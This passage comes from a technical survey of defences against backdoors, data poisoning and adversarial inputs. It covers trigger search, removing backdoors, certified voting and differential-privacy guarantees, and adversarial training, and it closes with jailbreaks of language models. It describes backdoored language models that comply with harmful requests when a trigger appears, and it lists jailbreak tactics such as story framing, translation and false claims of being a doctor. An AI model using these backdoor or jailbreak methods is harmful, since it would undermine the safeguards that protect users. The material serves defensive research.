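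The look-up was tested under easier conditions than a real defender would face. Its pool had about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger, so the trigger was always among the candidates, and each candidate was inserted where the attacker had put the trigger in training. If a model's vocabulary had 120,000 tokens, a random sample of 24,000 would have only a one-in-five chance of including a given trigger. Searching the whole vocabulary would take 18 million prompts, which is feasible. A two-token trigger has 14.4 billion possibilities, and searching them all would take over two trillion prompts.

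Some triggers are based on meaning rather than on a particular string. In one ToxScreen attack, the model turned negative whenever a conversation concerned a particular person, and no search over tokens is designed to find that. Triggers based on meaning can also work for related inputs the attacker didn't train on, which helps the defender. A model trained to respond to phrases for Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", up to 97% of the time.

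To tell triggers from jailbreaks, ToxScreen uses a second measurement. Let $B(\theta,x)$ be how strongly the model's internal signal for refusing is active on input $x$. The quantity $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of $\partial^2B/\partial\theta\,\partial x$, which describes how changes in the input alter the effect of the parameters on that signal. For a candidate $c$, the test computes

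$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(\text{input with }c)}{\sigma_1(\text{input without }c)}$$

A planted trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism and lowers this ratio more than most jailbreaks do. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the triggers. However, the paper gives the cut-off as 0.70 when it describes the method, so it isn't clear how well a cut-off fixed in advance would work.

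### Whether a trigger can be impossible to learn

If a trigger is a rule, such as a writing style, an attacker can produce a new triggered input for each one the defender blocks, so the defender needs to learn the rule. An attacker could prevent this by building the trigger on a cryptographic function that is easy to compute with a secret key but practically impossible to learn from examples.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved in October that an attacker can't install such a trigger through poisoned labels. Let $V(x)$ be 1 if $x$ is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker labels $m$ inputs according to $V$ and trains a model on this sample, $S$. If the backdoor works on new inputs, anyone can predict $V(x)$ by running the model on $x$ and checking whether it misbehaves:

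$$h_S(x)=B(\text{Train}(S),x)$$

Here $B$ is 1 if the backdoor fires and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker's training procedure is therefore also a method for learning the rule $V$ from $m$ labelled examples. A defender with $m$ labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same procedure and learn $V$ just as accurately. So if no efficient method can learn $V$, training on labels can't install it.

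Kaneko tested this on lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers to learn from, four attacked models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy on new lists, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. A hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The attacked models classified over 80% of their training lists correctly, but both they and the defender's models performed at chance on new lists.

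The theorem doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly, tamper with the randomness used in training, or optimise the poisoned inputs against a secret key. It also assumes the defender already has the labelled observations, which are hard to get. A defender who has access to the model and can recognise the bad output can label any input by running the model on it, but still has to find inputs that contain the trigger. If one logged request in a million contains it, finding 1,000 means checking about a billion requests. If the attacker hasn't used the backdoor yet, the logs won't contain any requests with the trigger.

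The training data contain triggered examples, but they aren't marked. A defender who could pick them out could delete them and retrain. The theorem is most useful after an attack, when investigators have collected some triggered inputs and want to block new variants.

Kaneko also tried to obtain observations with Piccolo, an existing trigger-search method, for backdoors that fired only when a text contained all of $k$ chosen strings. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight strings, the defender needed about three times as many, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search used the exact sentence that the backdoor produced, which makes it much easier than the search in ToxScreen.

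### Removing a backdoor without finding its trigger

Pruning removes parts of a network in the hope that the backdoor depends on them more than ordinary abilities do. Chen and colleagues describe a version in which the defender removes neurons that stay inactive on clean data, stops when accuracy has fallen by a set amount, and then trains the remaining network further.

ToxScreen's results show that cruder pruning can damage a model's general knowledge and even make some attacks more successful. Removing half the attention heads cut the success of attacks on refusals from 21% to 10%, but general-knowledge scores fell to about three-quarters of their original level. For backdoors that changed the tone of answers, removing 90% of the network raised attack success from 46% to between 61% and 81%, while general-knowledge scores fell to chance.

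*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) compared several treatments on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose backdoor made it comply with harmful requests. The figures are attack success rates, in percent, for three kinds of trigger.

| Treatment | Random string | Writing style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| Further training on refusals | 57.6 | 87.9 | 24.2 |
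| Setting half the fine-tuned parameters to zero | 74.8 | 91.9 | 70.7 |
| Storing weights at lower precision | 82.8 | 87.9 | 68.7 |
| Planting and removing a dummy backdoor | 1.0 | 7.1 | 2.0 |

In the dummy method, the defender first trains the model to comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger the defender chose, then trains it to refuse them despite that trigger. Removing this dummy backdoor also weakens the attacker's, apparently because the two backdoors change the model's later layers in similar ways. The model's general helpfulness scores didn't fall.

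Using a dummy backdoor to remove an attacker's backdoor works only if the defender knows what the attacker's backdoor does. Iwahana and colleagues found that a dummy backdoor for insulting answers didn't reliably remove one for harmful requests. They didn't test attackers who know about the defence and design a backdoor that changes the model in a different way.

*P2P* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also plants a harmless backdoor, but keeps it. It adds a known trigger to some training examples, gives those examples a new set of labels, and puts the same trigger on every input when the model is in use. On a film-review task, this cut the success rate of six attacks on a Llama model from nearly 100% to between 4% and 11%. Onion, a filter that deletes words that make a sentence less predictable, cut the rate to about 25% for three of these attacks but left it at about 94% for the other three.

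When the attacker's aim is unknown, it is safer to retrain without the suspect source, which requires records showing which data came from it. Developers can limit the damage in advance, without knowing which source is poisoned, for example by training separate models on separate parts of the data and combining their predictions by vote.

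## Training methods with a proven limit on the harm from bad data

Some training methods have a mathematically proven limit on the harm that a small number of undetected bad examples can do, even if the attacker knows the method. Statisticians worked out the first such limits for averages.

### Robust averages

In the 1960s, the statistician Peter Huber described contaminated data as a mixture:

$$P=(1-\varepsilon)X+\varepsilon N$$

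Most of the data come from the distribution $X$ that the analyst wants to study. A share $\varepsilon$ comes from a distribution $N$ that an adversary can choose freely.

Suppose 100 people weigh 75 kg on average, and someone replaces one entry of 75 kg with 7,575 kg. The mean doubles to 150 kg, and a larger false entry would move it further, without limit. The median moves at most to the next value in the sorted list. If clean data follow a bell curve and 5% of the sample is bad, an adversary shifts the median most by putting all the bad values on one side. The median $m$ then satisfies $0.95\,\Phi(m)=0.5$, where $\Phi(m)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $m$, so the median is off by only 0.066 standard deviations.

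The median's error is of order $\varepsilon$. No method can improve on that order, even with unlimited data, because two bell curves whose means differ by about $\varepsilon$ can become identical once the adversary adds different outliers to each (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019, *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*).

Machine learning usually involves averages of long vectors, such as gradients or a network's activations. Taking the median of each coordinate separately gives poor protection for such vectors, because the small errors can add up to a total on the order of $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of bad data. Suppose clean points have 10,000 independent coordinates, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the adversary puts 5% of the data at the point $(1,1,\dots,1)$. Every coordinate's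 median moves by 0.066, so the vector of medians is $0.066\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=6.6$ away from the true mean. The ordinary mean would be off by only 5. Discarding distant points doesn't help, because the bad points and typical clean points are both about 100 from the true mean.

The bad points do stand out as a group, because they all lie in the same direction. The variance along that direction is about 476 instead of 1. Spectral signatures, the filter for poisoned images, use the same effect but remove points only once. In general, a share $\varepsilon$ of the points that moves the mean by $\delta$ adds roughly $\delta^2/\varepsilon$ or more to the variance. The filtering algorithm uses this repeatedly:

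1. Compute the mean of the data and the direction in which they vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is close to what clean data would have, stop and return the mean.
3. Otherwise, take the share $\varepsilon$ of points furthest from the mean along that direction, and score each by its squared distance.
4. Delete each of these points with a probability proportional to its score, and return to step 1.

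Filtering also deletes some clean points, but on average it deletes at least as many bad ones. If the clean data have thin tails like a bell curve's and a known variance, the error of the filtered mean is of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$. If the analyst knows only that the variance is at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the error is of order $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$. Neither bound grows with the number of dimensions, though the amount of data needed does. Ignoring constant factors, 5% contamination gives errors of about 0.09 and 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 5 for the unfiltered mean in the example.

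Training averages gradients at every step, and a developer can replace that average with a robust one. This limits general damage but doesn't rule out a backdoor, which barely affects the average loss on clean data.

### Deep Partition Aggregation

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proved a limit for individual predictions, which does cover backdoors. The method splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part, and has the models vote on each input. It assigns each example to a part using a hash of the example's contents, so adding or removing one example doesn't move any others.

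Suppose the leading answer gets $V_1$ votes and the runner-up $V_2$. One added or removed example changes one part, and so at most one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the leader to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. After $k$ changes, the lead is still at least $V_1-V_2-2k$, so the prediction can't change if

$$V_1-V_2\ge 2k+1$$

With 250 models and a vote of 180 to 50, the lead is 130 and the prediction is certified against $k = 64$ changes. A 65th change could produce a tie, which a fixed tie-breaking rule might or might not settle in favour of the original prediction. Certifying a prediction against 250 changes requires a lead of 501, which takes 501 models if they all agree and 835 if they split 80% to 20%.

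Altering an example counts as two changes, because the new version may go into a different part. The proof also requires training to be repeatable, since otherwise a model could change even if its data didn't. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed.

If the data already contain up to $k$ poisoned examples, the certificate shows that the vote would have been the same without them, but not that the answer is right. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the certificate also applies to inputs with a trigger, as long as the trigger can't make models trained on clean data misclassify them.

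The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model is trained on so little data. In the table, the median certificate is the number of changes at which half of all test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

| Data and permitted attack | Models | Accuracy | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, any change | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST digits, any change | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
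| CIFAR-10 photographs, any change | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, any change | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, any change | 1,000 | 44.5% | none |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, labels only | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, labels only | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

A model can learn to read digits from 50 examples but can't learn to recognise photographs from so few. The last two rows assume that the attacker can change only labels, so all the models can share features learned from the complete set of unlabelled images, and 50 labels each are enough to learn the rest. Splitting the data therefore reduces accuracy only slightly if most of what a model needs to know comes from a source the developer trusts.

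The certificate may also be too low, because it assumes that one bad example is enough to change a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many wrong labels it takes to change each model's vote. An ensemble of 10 models then had a median certificate on CIFAR-10 up to 26.5% higher than an ensemble of 1,000 did. The method works only for label changes, and the main results are for idealised networks of infinite width.

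*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the certificates in another way, by using each example to train several models. There may be little room for further improvement if the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true. In that case, voting among models trained on separate parts of the data is already within a constant factor of the best possible robustness, provided the models learn from as few examples as possible.

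### Differential privacy

Researchers designed differential privacy to stop a trained model from revealing any one person's record. It does this by limiting how much one record can affect training, which also limits the effect of poisoned records. In the usual version, each training step caps the length of every example's gradient and adds random noise to their sum.

Let $a$ be the privacy parameter. (It is usually written $\varepsilon$, which here already means the share of bad data.) A training method $\mathcal M$ is private if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $B$ of possible models,

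$$P(\mathcal M(D)\in B)\le e^{a}\,P(\mathcal M(D')\in B)+\delta$$

where $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. Now let $B$ be all the models with a certain backdoor, and let $p_0$ be the probability of getting one of them from clean data. An attacker who changes $k$ records can be treated as changing them one at a time, so with $\delta=0$ the probability becomes at most

$$p_k\le e^{ka}\,p_0$$

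*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) proves the equivalent result for an attacker who wants to reduce some quantity. To reduce it by a factor of $\tau$, the attacker must change at least $\frac1a\ln\tau$ records.

This guarantee weakens exponentially with the number of poisoned examples. If $a=0.1$ and $p_0$ is 0.1%, the limit is 0.27% with 10 poisoned examples and 15% with 50. With 70, it exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Keeping the limit below 1% with 250 poisoned examples requires $a\approx0.009$. A positive $\delta$ adds $\delta(e^{ka}-1)/(e^a-1)$ to the limit.

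Stronger privacy requires more noise, which reduces accuracy. In *Witches' Brew* (2020), adding enough noise to push an attack's success rate below 15% reduced validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 by over 20%. Language models have since become more practical to train this way. *VaultGemma* (2025) introduced a one-billion-parameter model trained entirely with differential privacy, and reports that it still performs worse than ordinary models. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured how much of each model's text was factually correct. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size. The two models come from different generations, so privacy may not account for the whole difference.

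*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) calls differential privacy a strong defence because it works whatever the attacker's aim, but also a weak one because it works only against a limited attacker and requires added noise.

To certify a particular prediction, a developer also has to train many models to estimate how often private training produces it. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) does this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a tighter calculation of the guarantee. It also adds noise to the test input, so the certificate covers an attacker who alters both the training data and the input. The paper points out that an earlier analysis ignored part of the effect of poisoning several records at once, so a published certificate can be wrong.

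In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) combine voting with noise. They train each model on a random, noisy sample of the data, which gives a stronger certificate if the attacker can make only small changes to each image. On MNIST, doubling the size of the permitted change removed nearly all of this advantage. They had to train 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

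### Certificates for generated text

A language model chooses each token partly from the ones before it, so one changed token can alter the rest of the answer. A certificate for the tenth token is therefore of little use unless the first nine are certified too. In February 2026, *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended the voting method to text. It distinguishes stability, a guarantee that no token in the answer can change, from validity, a guarantee that the answer can't become a particular harmful one.

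Suppose a model advises someone to clean a worktop with bleach and water. If poisoning changes the first word of the answer from "You" to "To", the answer is not stable, but the change does no harm. A validity certificate would rule out an answer that recommends mixing bleach with ammonia.

Validity is easier to certify. In the vote of 180 to 50, 65 changes could be enough to make the runner-up win, while a harmful token with no votes would need about 90 to overtake the leader. However, the developer has to list the harmful outputs in advance, and an attacker can get around the list by rewording the same advice.

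This is less of a problem when a model chooses from a fixed list. Ghitu and Wicker trained an agent to choose among 150 software tools and treated every wrong tool as harmful. They split 50,000 examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter language model on each part. The median certificate was 249 changes, or 0.5% of the data, and the maximum possible with 500 models was 250.

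The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker don't compare it with one model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so the loss of accuracy isn't known. Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but not the extra computation. Training only the last three layers of each copy made answers up to 5.9 times faster, but reduced the median certificate to 163 and accuracy to 54%.

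For safety training, they split a set of human preferences between answers into 20 parts and tested three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The table gives the share of prompts with a certified first token, as a range across the three models.

| Guarantee | 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability, plain vote | 86–95% | 45–70% | 10–46% |
| Stability, with a run-off between leading tokens | 100% | 91–96% | 42–62% |
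| Validity | 100% | 96–99% | 26–55% |

Guarantees for longer passages are weaker. With a plain vote, the stable part of an answer averaged about six tokens with one change and less than one token with nine. For validity, the averages were 20 to 25 tokens with one change and 8 to 9 with nine.

Ghitu and Wicker also report validity rates of 93% to 99% after nine changes when an attacker must target many prompts with the same poisoned data. These collective rates look too high. An attacker who controls nine of the 20 models controls nine votes on every prompt. For one model, Gemma2-2B, the individual results don't rule out an attack with seven well-chosen changes on about a third of the prompts. Under the same worst-case assumption, corrupting nine models picked at random would overturn the results on most of those prompts at once, so the collective rate should be at most about 75%, not the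 reported 95.5%. A possible cause is the printed formula, which treats a model as impossible to corrupt unless it already votes for the harmful token, while the accompanying explanation describes the opposite.

The paper's best-known result was measured in an experiment rather than proven. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data to make models mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla, after the words "What do you think?". In their summary, voting reduced the attack success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. Those figures cover only the attacks that worked best on a single model, and several others succeeded less than 10% of the time even without the defence.

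Poisoning 10% of the data far exceeds the nine changes that a vote among 20 models is certified to withstand, and it probably put poison in every part. Voting may not be the main reason for the fall. Each of the 20 models trained for 250 steps, while the single model trained for 5,000. A single model trained for 250 steps might also have learned less from the poison, but the paper doesn't test one.

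### Whether a certificate is worth its cost

The table compares attacks from earlier sections with the smallest number of models that could certify a prediction against them.

| Attack | Poisoned examples | Models needed |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to German after a trigger, in fine-tuning | 50–90 | 101–181 |
| Gibberish after a trigger, in pretraining | 250 | 501 |
| Running an attacker's program, in pretraining | roughly 500,000 | about 1,000,000 |

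The tool-choosing agent's median certificate of 249 is more than enough for the first attack. Certificates are much less practical for pretraining. The largest model in the 250-document study has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting those tokens into 501 parts would leave about 520 million in each, which is enough for a model with only 26 million parameters by the same rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

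Fine-tuning avoids this problem because every copy starts from a capable pretrained model, but the certificate then doesn't cover the pretraining data. A backdoor in the shared model would be in all 500 copies, and they could all vote for the same wrong answer.

The best argument for these methods is that a certificate holds whatever the poison looks like, whereas filters rely on guessing, and some poison has survived every filter tried on it. The protection is probably greater than the certified number. If it took ten poisoned examples to change one model's vote, an attacker would need about 2,500 to change 250 votes. A developer can also put all of one contributor's examples in the same part of the data, so that the certified number refers to dishonest contributors instead of poisoned examples. That helps only if an attacker can't easily open many accounts.

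Besides the computation, the main drawback of voting is the harm to small groups. If a developer divided the Waterbirds images at random among 250 models, about 80% of the models would be trained on none of the 56 images of waterbirds on land, and the vote would probably misclassify such birds. Differential privacy has a similar drawback, because it limits the influence of a few genuine examples as much as that of a few planted ones.

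A certificate is therefore most useful for fine-tuning on data from outsiders, when the developer trusts the pretrained model, the model has few possible outputs, and a wrong output could do serious harm. An agent that chooses which payment tool to call is one example. For a general chatbot, the money is probably better spent on checking data sources.

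## Training models to withstand adversarial inputs

An attacker can fool a model trained on clean data by altering its inputs after training. Researchers usually study this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), each with 256 possible levels. In the standard test, the attacker may change every number by up to 8 levels, which is usually hard to notice. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, includes a conventionally trained network that classifies 94.78% of the original photographs correctly and 0.00% of the attacked ones.

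Such small changes do so much damage because they add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers by a weight of +1 or −1 and adds the results. Random changes of 8 levels mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 440 levels. An attacker who raises every number that has a positive weight and lowers the rest moves it by 24,576 levels, 55 times as far. Real networks are more complicated, but an attacker can use the gradient of the loss to find which way to push each number.

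### The training loop

Adversarial training minimises the loss on the most harmful permitted version of each example:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\,\ell(\theta;x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the input, and the budget $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the 8-level budget allows every $\delta$ with no entry larger than 8/255 in absolute value. Group DRO has the same min-max form, but takes the maximum over groups of examples instead of versions of one example.

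Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use the following loop, which is typical:

1. Take a batch of training images and add a small random change to each.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and move every number by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If any number is now more than 8/255 from its original value, move it back to that limit.
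4. Do steps 2 and 3 ten times.
5. Update the model's parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping their original labels.
6. Take the next batch and search again, because the changes that fooled the old model may not fool the new one.

With the search, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) justifies step 5 with Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation. If the search has found the worst change, a training step that lowers the loss on that altered image also lowers the worst-case loss. Ten search steps only approximate the worst change, so a model may resist the attack used in training and still fail against a better one. RobustBench therefore tests models with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model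 still classifies correctly under attack.

Many of the best models use a variant called TRADES, whose loss has two parts:

$$\ell(\theta;x,y)+\beta\max_{\delta\in S}D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x+\delta)\big)$$

The first part rewards the right answer on the original image. The second part penalises any difference between the model's predictions for the original and altered images. $\beta$ sets the balance between the two parts. The second part doesn't use the label $y$, so a developer can also compute it for unlabelled images.

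### What more data contribute

A model can need far more training examples to resist attacks than to be accurate on ordinary inputs. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) analyses a simplified task with two classes and $d$ input numbers, each of which an attacker can change by up to $\varepsilon$. If $n_0$ examples are enough for reasonable ordinary accuracy, robust accuracy takes roughly $n_0\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$. With $n_0=10$, $d$ = 10 million and $\varepsilon=0.25$, that is about 625 examples instead of 10, ignoring constant factors. When examples are few, the weight the model learns for each input number is mostly noise. The resulting errors cancel out on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can change the inputs to make them add up.

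Carmon and colleagues proved that the additional examples in this task don't need labels. They tested the idea on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 labelled training images. They trained an ordinary classifier, used it to label 500,000 similar photographs from a larger collection, and ran adversarial training on all 550,000 images. Robust accuracy rose from 55.4% to 62.5%, and accuracy on unaltered images rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. RobustBench's stronger test later lowered the robust accuracies to 53.08% and 59.53%, but most of the gain remained. Ordinary training on the same enlarged set gave 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, so the extra data improved robustness only in combination with adversarial training.

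The extra images have to resemble the original ones. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that increasing the number of added images from 200,000 to 500,000 raised robust accuracy by 1.83 points. But it also notes that the more images a developer extracts from the larger collection, the less likely they are to belong to any of the ten classes.

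Image generators removed the need for an outside collection. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), images from a diffusion model, which creates pictures by gradually removing noise, raised robust accuracy from 57.14% to 66.10%. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a better generator and reached 70.69% with their largest network and 50 million generated images. The same network reached 65.54% with 1 million images and 67.92% with 5 million, although training also ran longer on the larger sets.

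Training on generated images helps even though the generator learned from the same 50,000 photographs, partly because adversarial training on a small set overfits badly. Robustness on test images starts to fall while the training loss is still improving. Wang and colleagues report that the generated images eliminated this problem.

| Year | Extra images used | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
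| 2017 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 500,000 unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Data don't account for the whole rise, because the networks also grew. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* notes that the best models are often very large and come from industrial laboratories with big computing budgets.

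Progress on this benchmark has since slowed. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found in July 2026 that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024. The leading CIFAR-10 model had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, where the perturbation budget is 4 levels, the leading model had 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% robust accuracy.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) also trains the classifier to match the generator's internal features. Its best CIFAR-10 model has higher clean accuracy (95.13%) but lower robust accuracy (72.03%) than the leading model. On ImageNet, training with 4 million generated images raised one network's robust accuracy from 49.40% to 54.34%, and adding feature matching raised it to 56.42%.

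Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how far more data and larger models could go. They trained models of many sizes and fitted a formula for the loss, which for perfect synthetic data is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants (this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the one in TRADES). However large $N$ and $D$ become, the loss can't fall below $E$, which corresponds to about 90% robust accuracy. Getting there would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time.

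One reason for the limit is that some attacked images no longer match their labels. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 attacked images that fooled the best model, and the team classed 727 of them as invalid. Without those 727, the model's robust accuracy would be 79.49% instead of 73.71%. If people classified every test image outside the 2,629 correctly, their average accuracy on the full test would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. The three reviewers are a small sample and may be biased because they all worked on the project, but the result suggests that 100% is the wrong target for this test.

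### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models seldom report how accurate the same network would be with ordinary training. Bunzel made this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. The table covers the 90 for which there was a published accuracy for the exact network with ordinary training.

| Test | Models | Mean change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, up to 8 levels per number | 41 | −7.9 |
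| CIFAR-10, limit on the total change | 9 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), up to 8 levels | 10 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, up to 4 levels | 30 | −8.5 |

These averages are approximate because they include old models and combine accuracies from different training recipes. For a developer choosing a model today, it may be more useful to compare the most robust model with the best ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-10 images that haven't been attacked, the most robust model gets 6.4% wrong, nearly 13 times the ordinary classifier's 0.5%.

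Some of the loss in accuracy on unmodified inputs is hard to avoid. Suppose a faint texture, 4 levels strong, predicts the class correctly 95% of the time. An ordinary model should use it. But an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 levels can replace it with the opposite texture, so a robust model has to ignore the texture and lose the information it carries.

The rest of the drop in clean accuracy may come partly from having too little data, since the unlabelled photographs in Carmon and colleagues' study raised clean accuracy by 4.8 points and also improved robust accuracy. Changes to the training method have helped less. *Generalist++* (2025), which combines ordinary and adversarial training, raised clean accuracy on ImageNet from 64.02% to 65.48% and robust accuracy by 0.92 points.

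### Changes outside the training budget

Robustness to one budget carries over only partly to others. Instead of limiting the change in each number to 8 levels, a budget can cap the total length of the change, $\sqrt{\sum_j\delta_j^2}$, at 0.5. An attacker can then change a single number by 127 levels, but can't change all of them by 8, because that change would have a length of 1.74. Wang and colleagues' large network scored 84.86% against attacks within this budget when they trained it for the same budget. Huang and colleagues report that the same type of network scored 69.78% against these attacks when trained for the 8-level budget, which is 15 points lower but still far above the 0% of an ordinary network.

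Attackers don't have to respect either limit. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites earlier work in which shifting the hue and saturation of images, without changing their brightness, cut the accuracy of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to below 10%. Before training, a developer therefore has to decide which changes the model is likely to encounter in use, and can't assume that a model with a high RobustBench score will withstand the others.

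### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training gives no guarantee that a better attack won't succeed. Randomised smoothing does, within a limited distance. Like the vote-based certificates against poisoned data, it relies on a large lead in a vote, but here a single model $f$ votes on many noisy copies of one input:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$$

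Suppose $f$ gives answer A on a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies and answer B, the runner-up, on a share $p_B$. An attacker who shifts the input by a distance $r$ moves the whole cloud of copies by the same distance. The defender knows how much of the original cloud gets answer A, but not which part. In the worst case, a flat boundary at right angles to the shift separates the copies that get A from the rest, and the cloud moves straight towards it. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about statistical tests.

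Only the noise in the direction of the shift now matters, and it follows a bell curve. If $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point, the boundary starts at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from the cloud's centre and ends up $r$ closer. A's share is then at least $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma\big)$. By the same argument, B's share is at most $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+r/\sigma\big)$. A stays ahead as long as $r$ is less than

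$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is $0.25\times(1.28+1.28)\approx0.64$. At that distance, both worst-case shares are 50%. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that nobody can certify a larger radius from these two probabilities alone.

A radius of 0.64 allows only a small change to a CIFAR-10 photograph, just under 3 levels per number if spread evenly. The defender also has to estimate $p_A$ by running the model many times. Carmon and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance of error. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same answer, the defender can claim only that $p_A$ is at least 0.9993. With $\sigma=0.5$, that gives a radius of 1.6, which is still too small to cover a change of 8 levels to every number. More noise would increase the radius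 for the same probabilities, but it would also make the picture harder to recognise.

Extra data help here too. The 500,000 unlabelled photographs raised certified accuracy by 5 points in Carmon and colleagues' tests. *LipNeXt* (2026) uses a different kind of certificate, which limits how fast a network's output can change with its input. Making its networks larger raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, and adding generated images remedied the drop.

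### Language models

Text has no counterpart to the 8-level budget, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request and a complete rewrite can preserve it. An attacker seeking harmful help from a model can put the request in a story, translate it, or claim to be a doctor. The set $S$ in the training objective would have to contain every prompt with the same intent, and nobody can list or search all of them.

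One approach is to train on adversarial prompts. A search program or another language model produces jailbreaks, and the developer trains the model to refuse them. The alternative is to alter the model's internal representations. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, on which small changes are possible, so the developer can use much the same loop as for images:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(\theta;h(x)+\delta,\,y_{\text{refusal}}\big)\Big]$$

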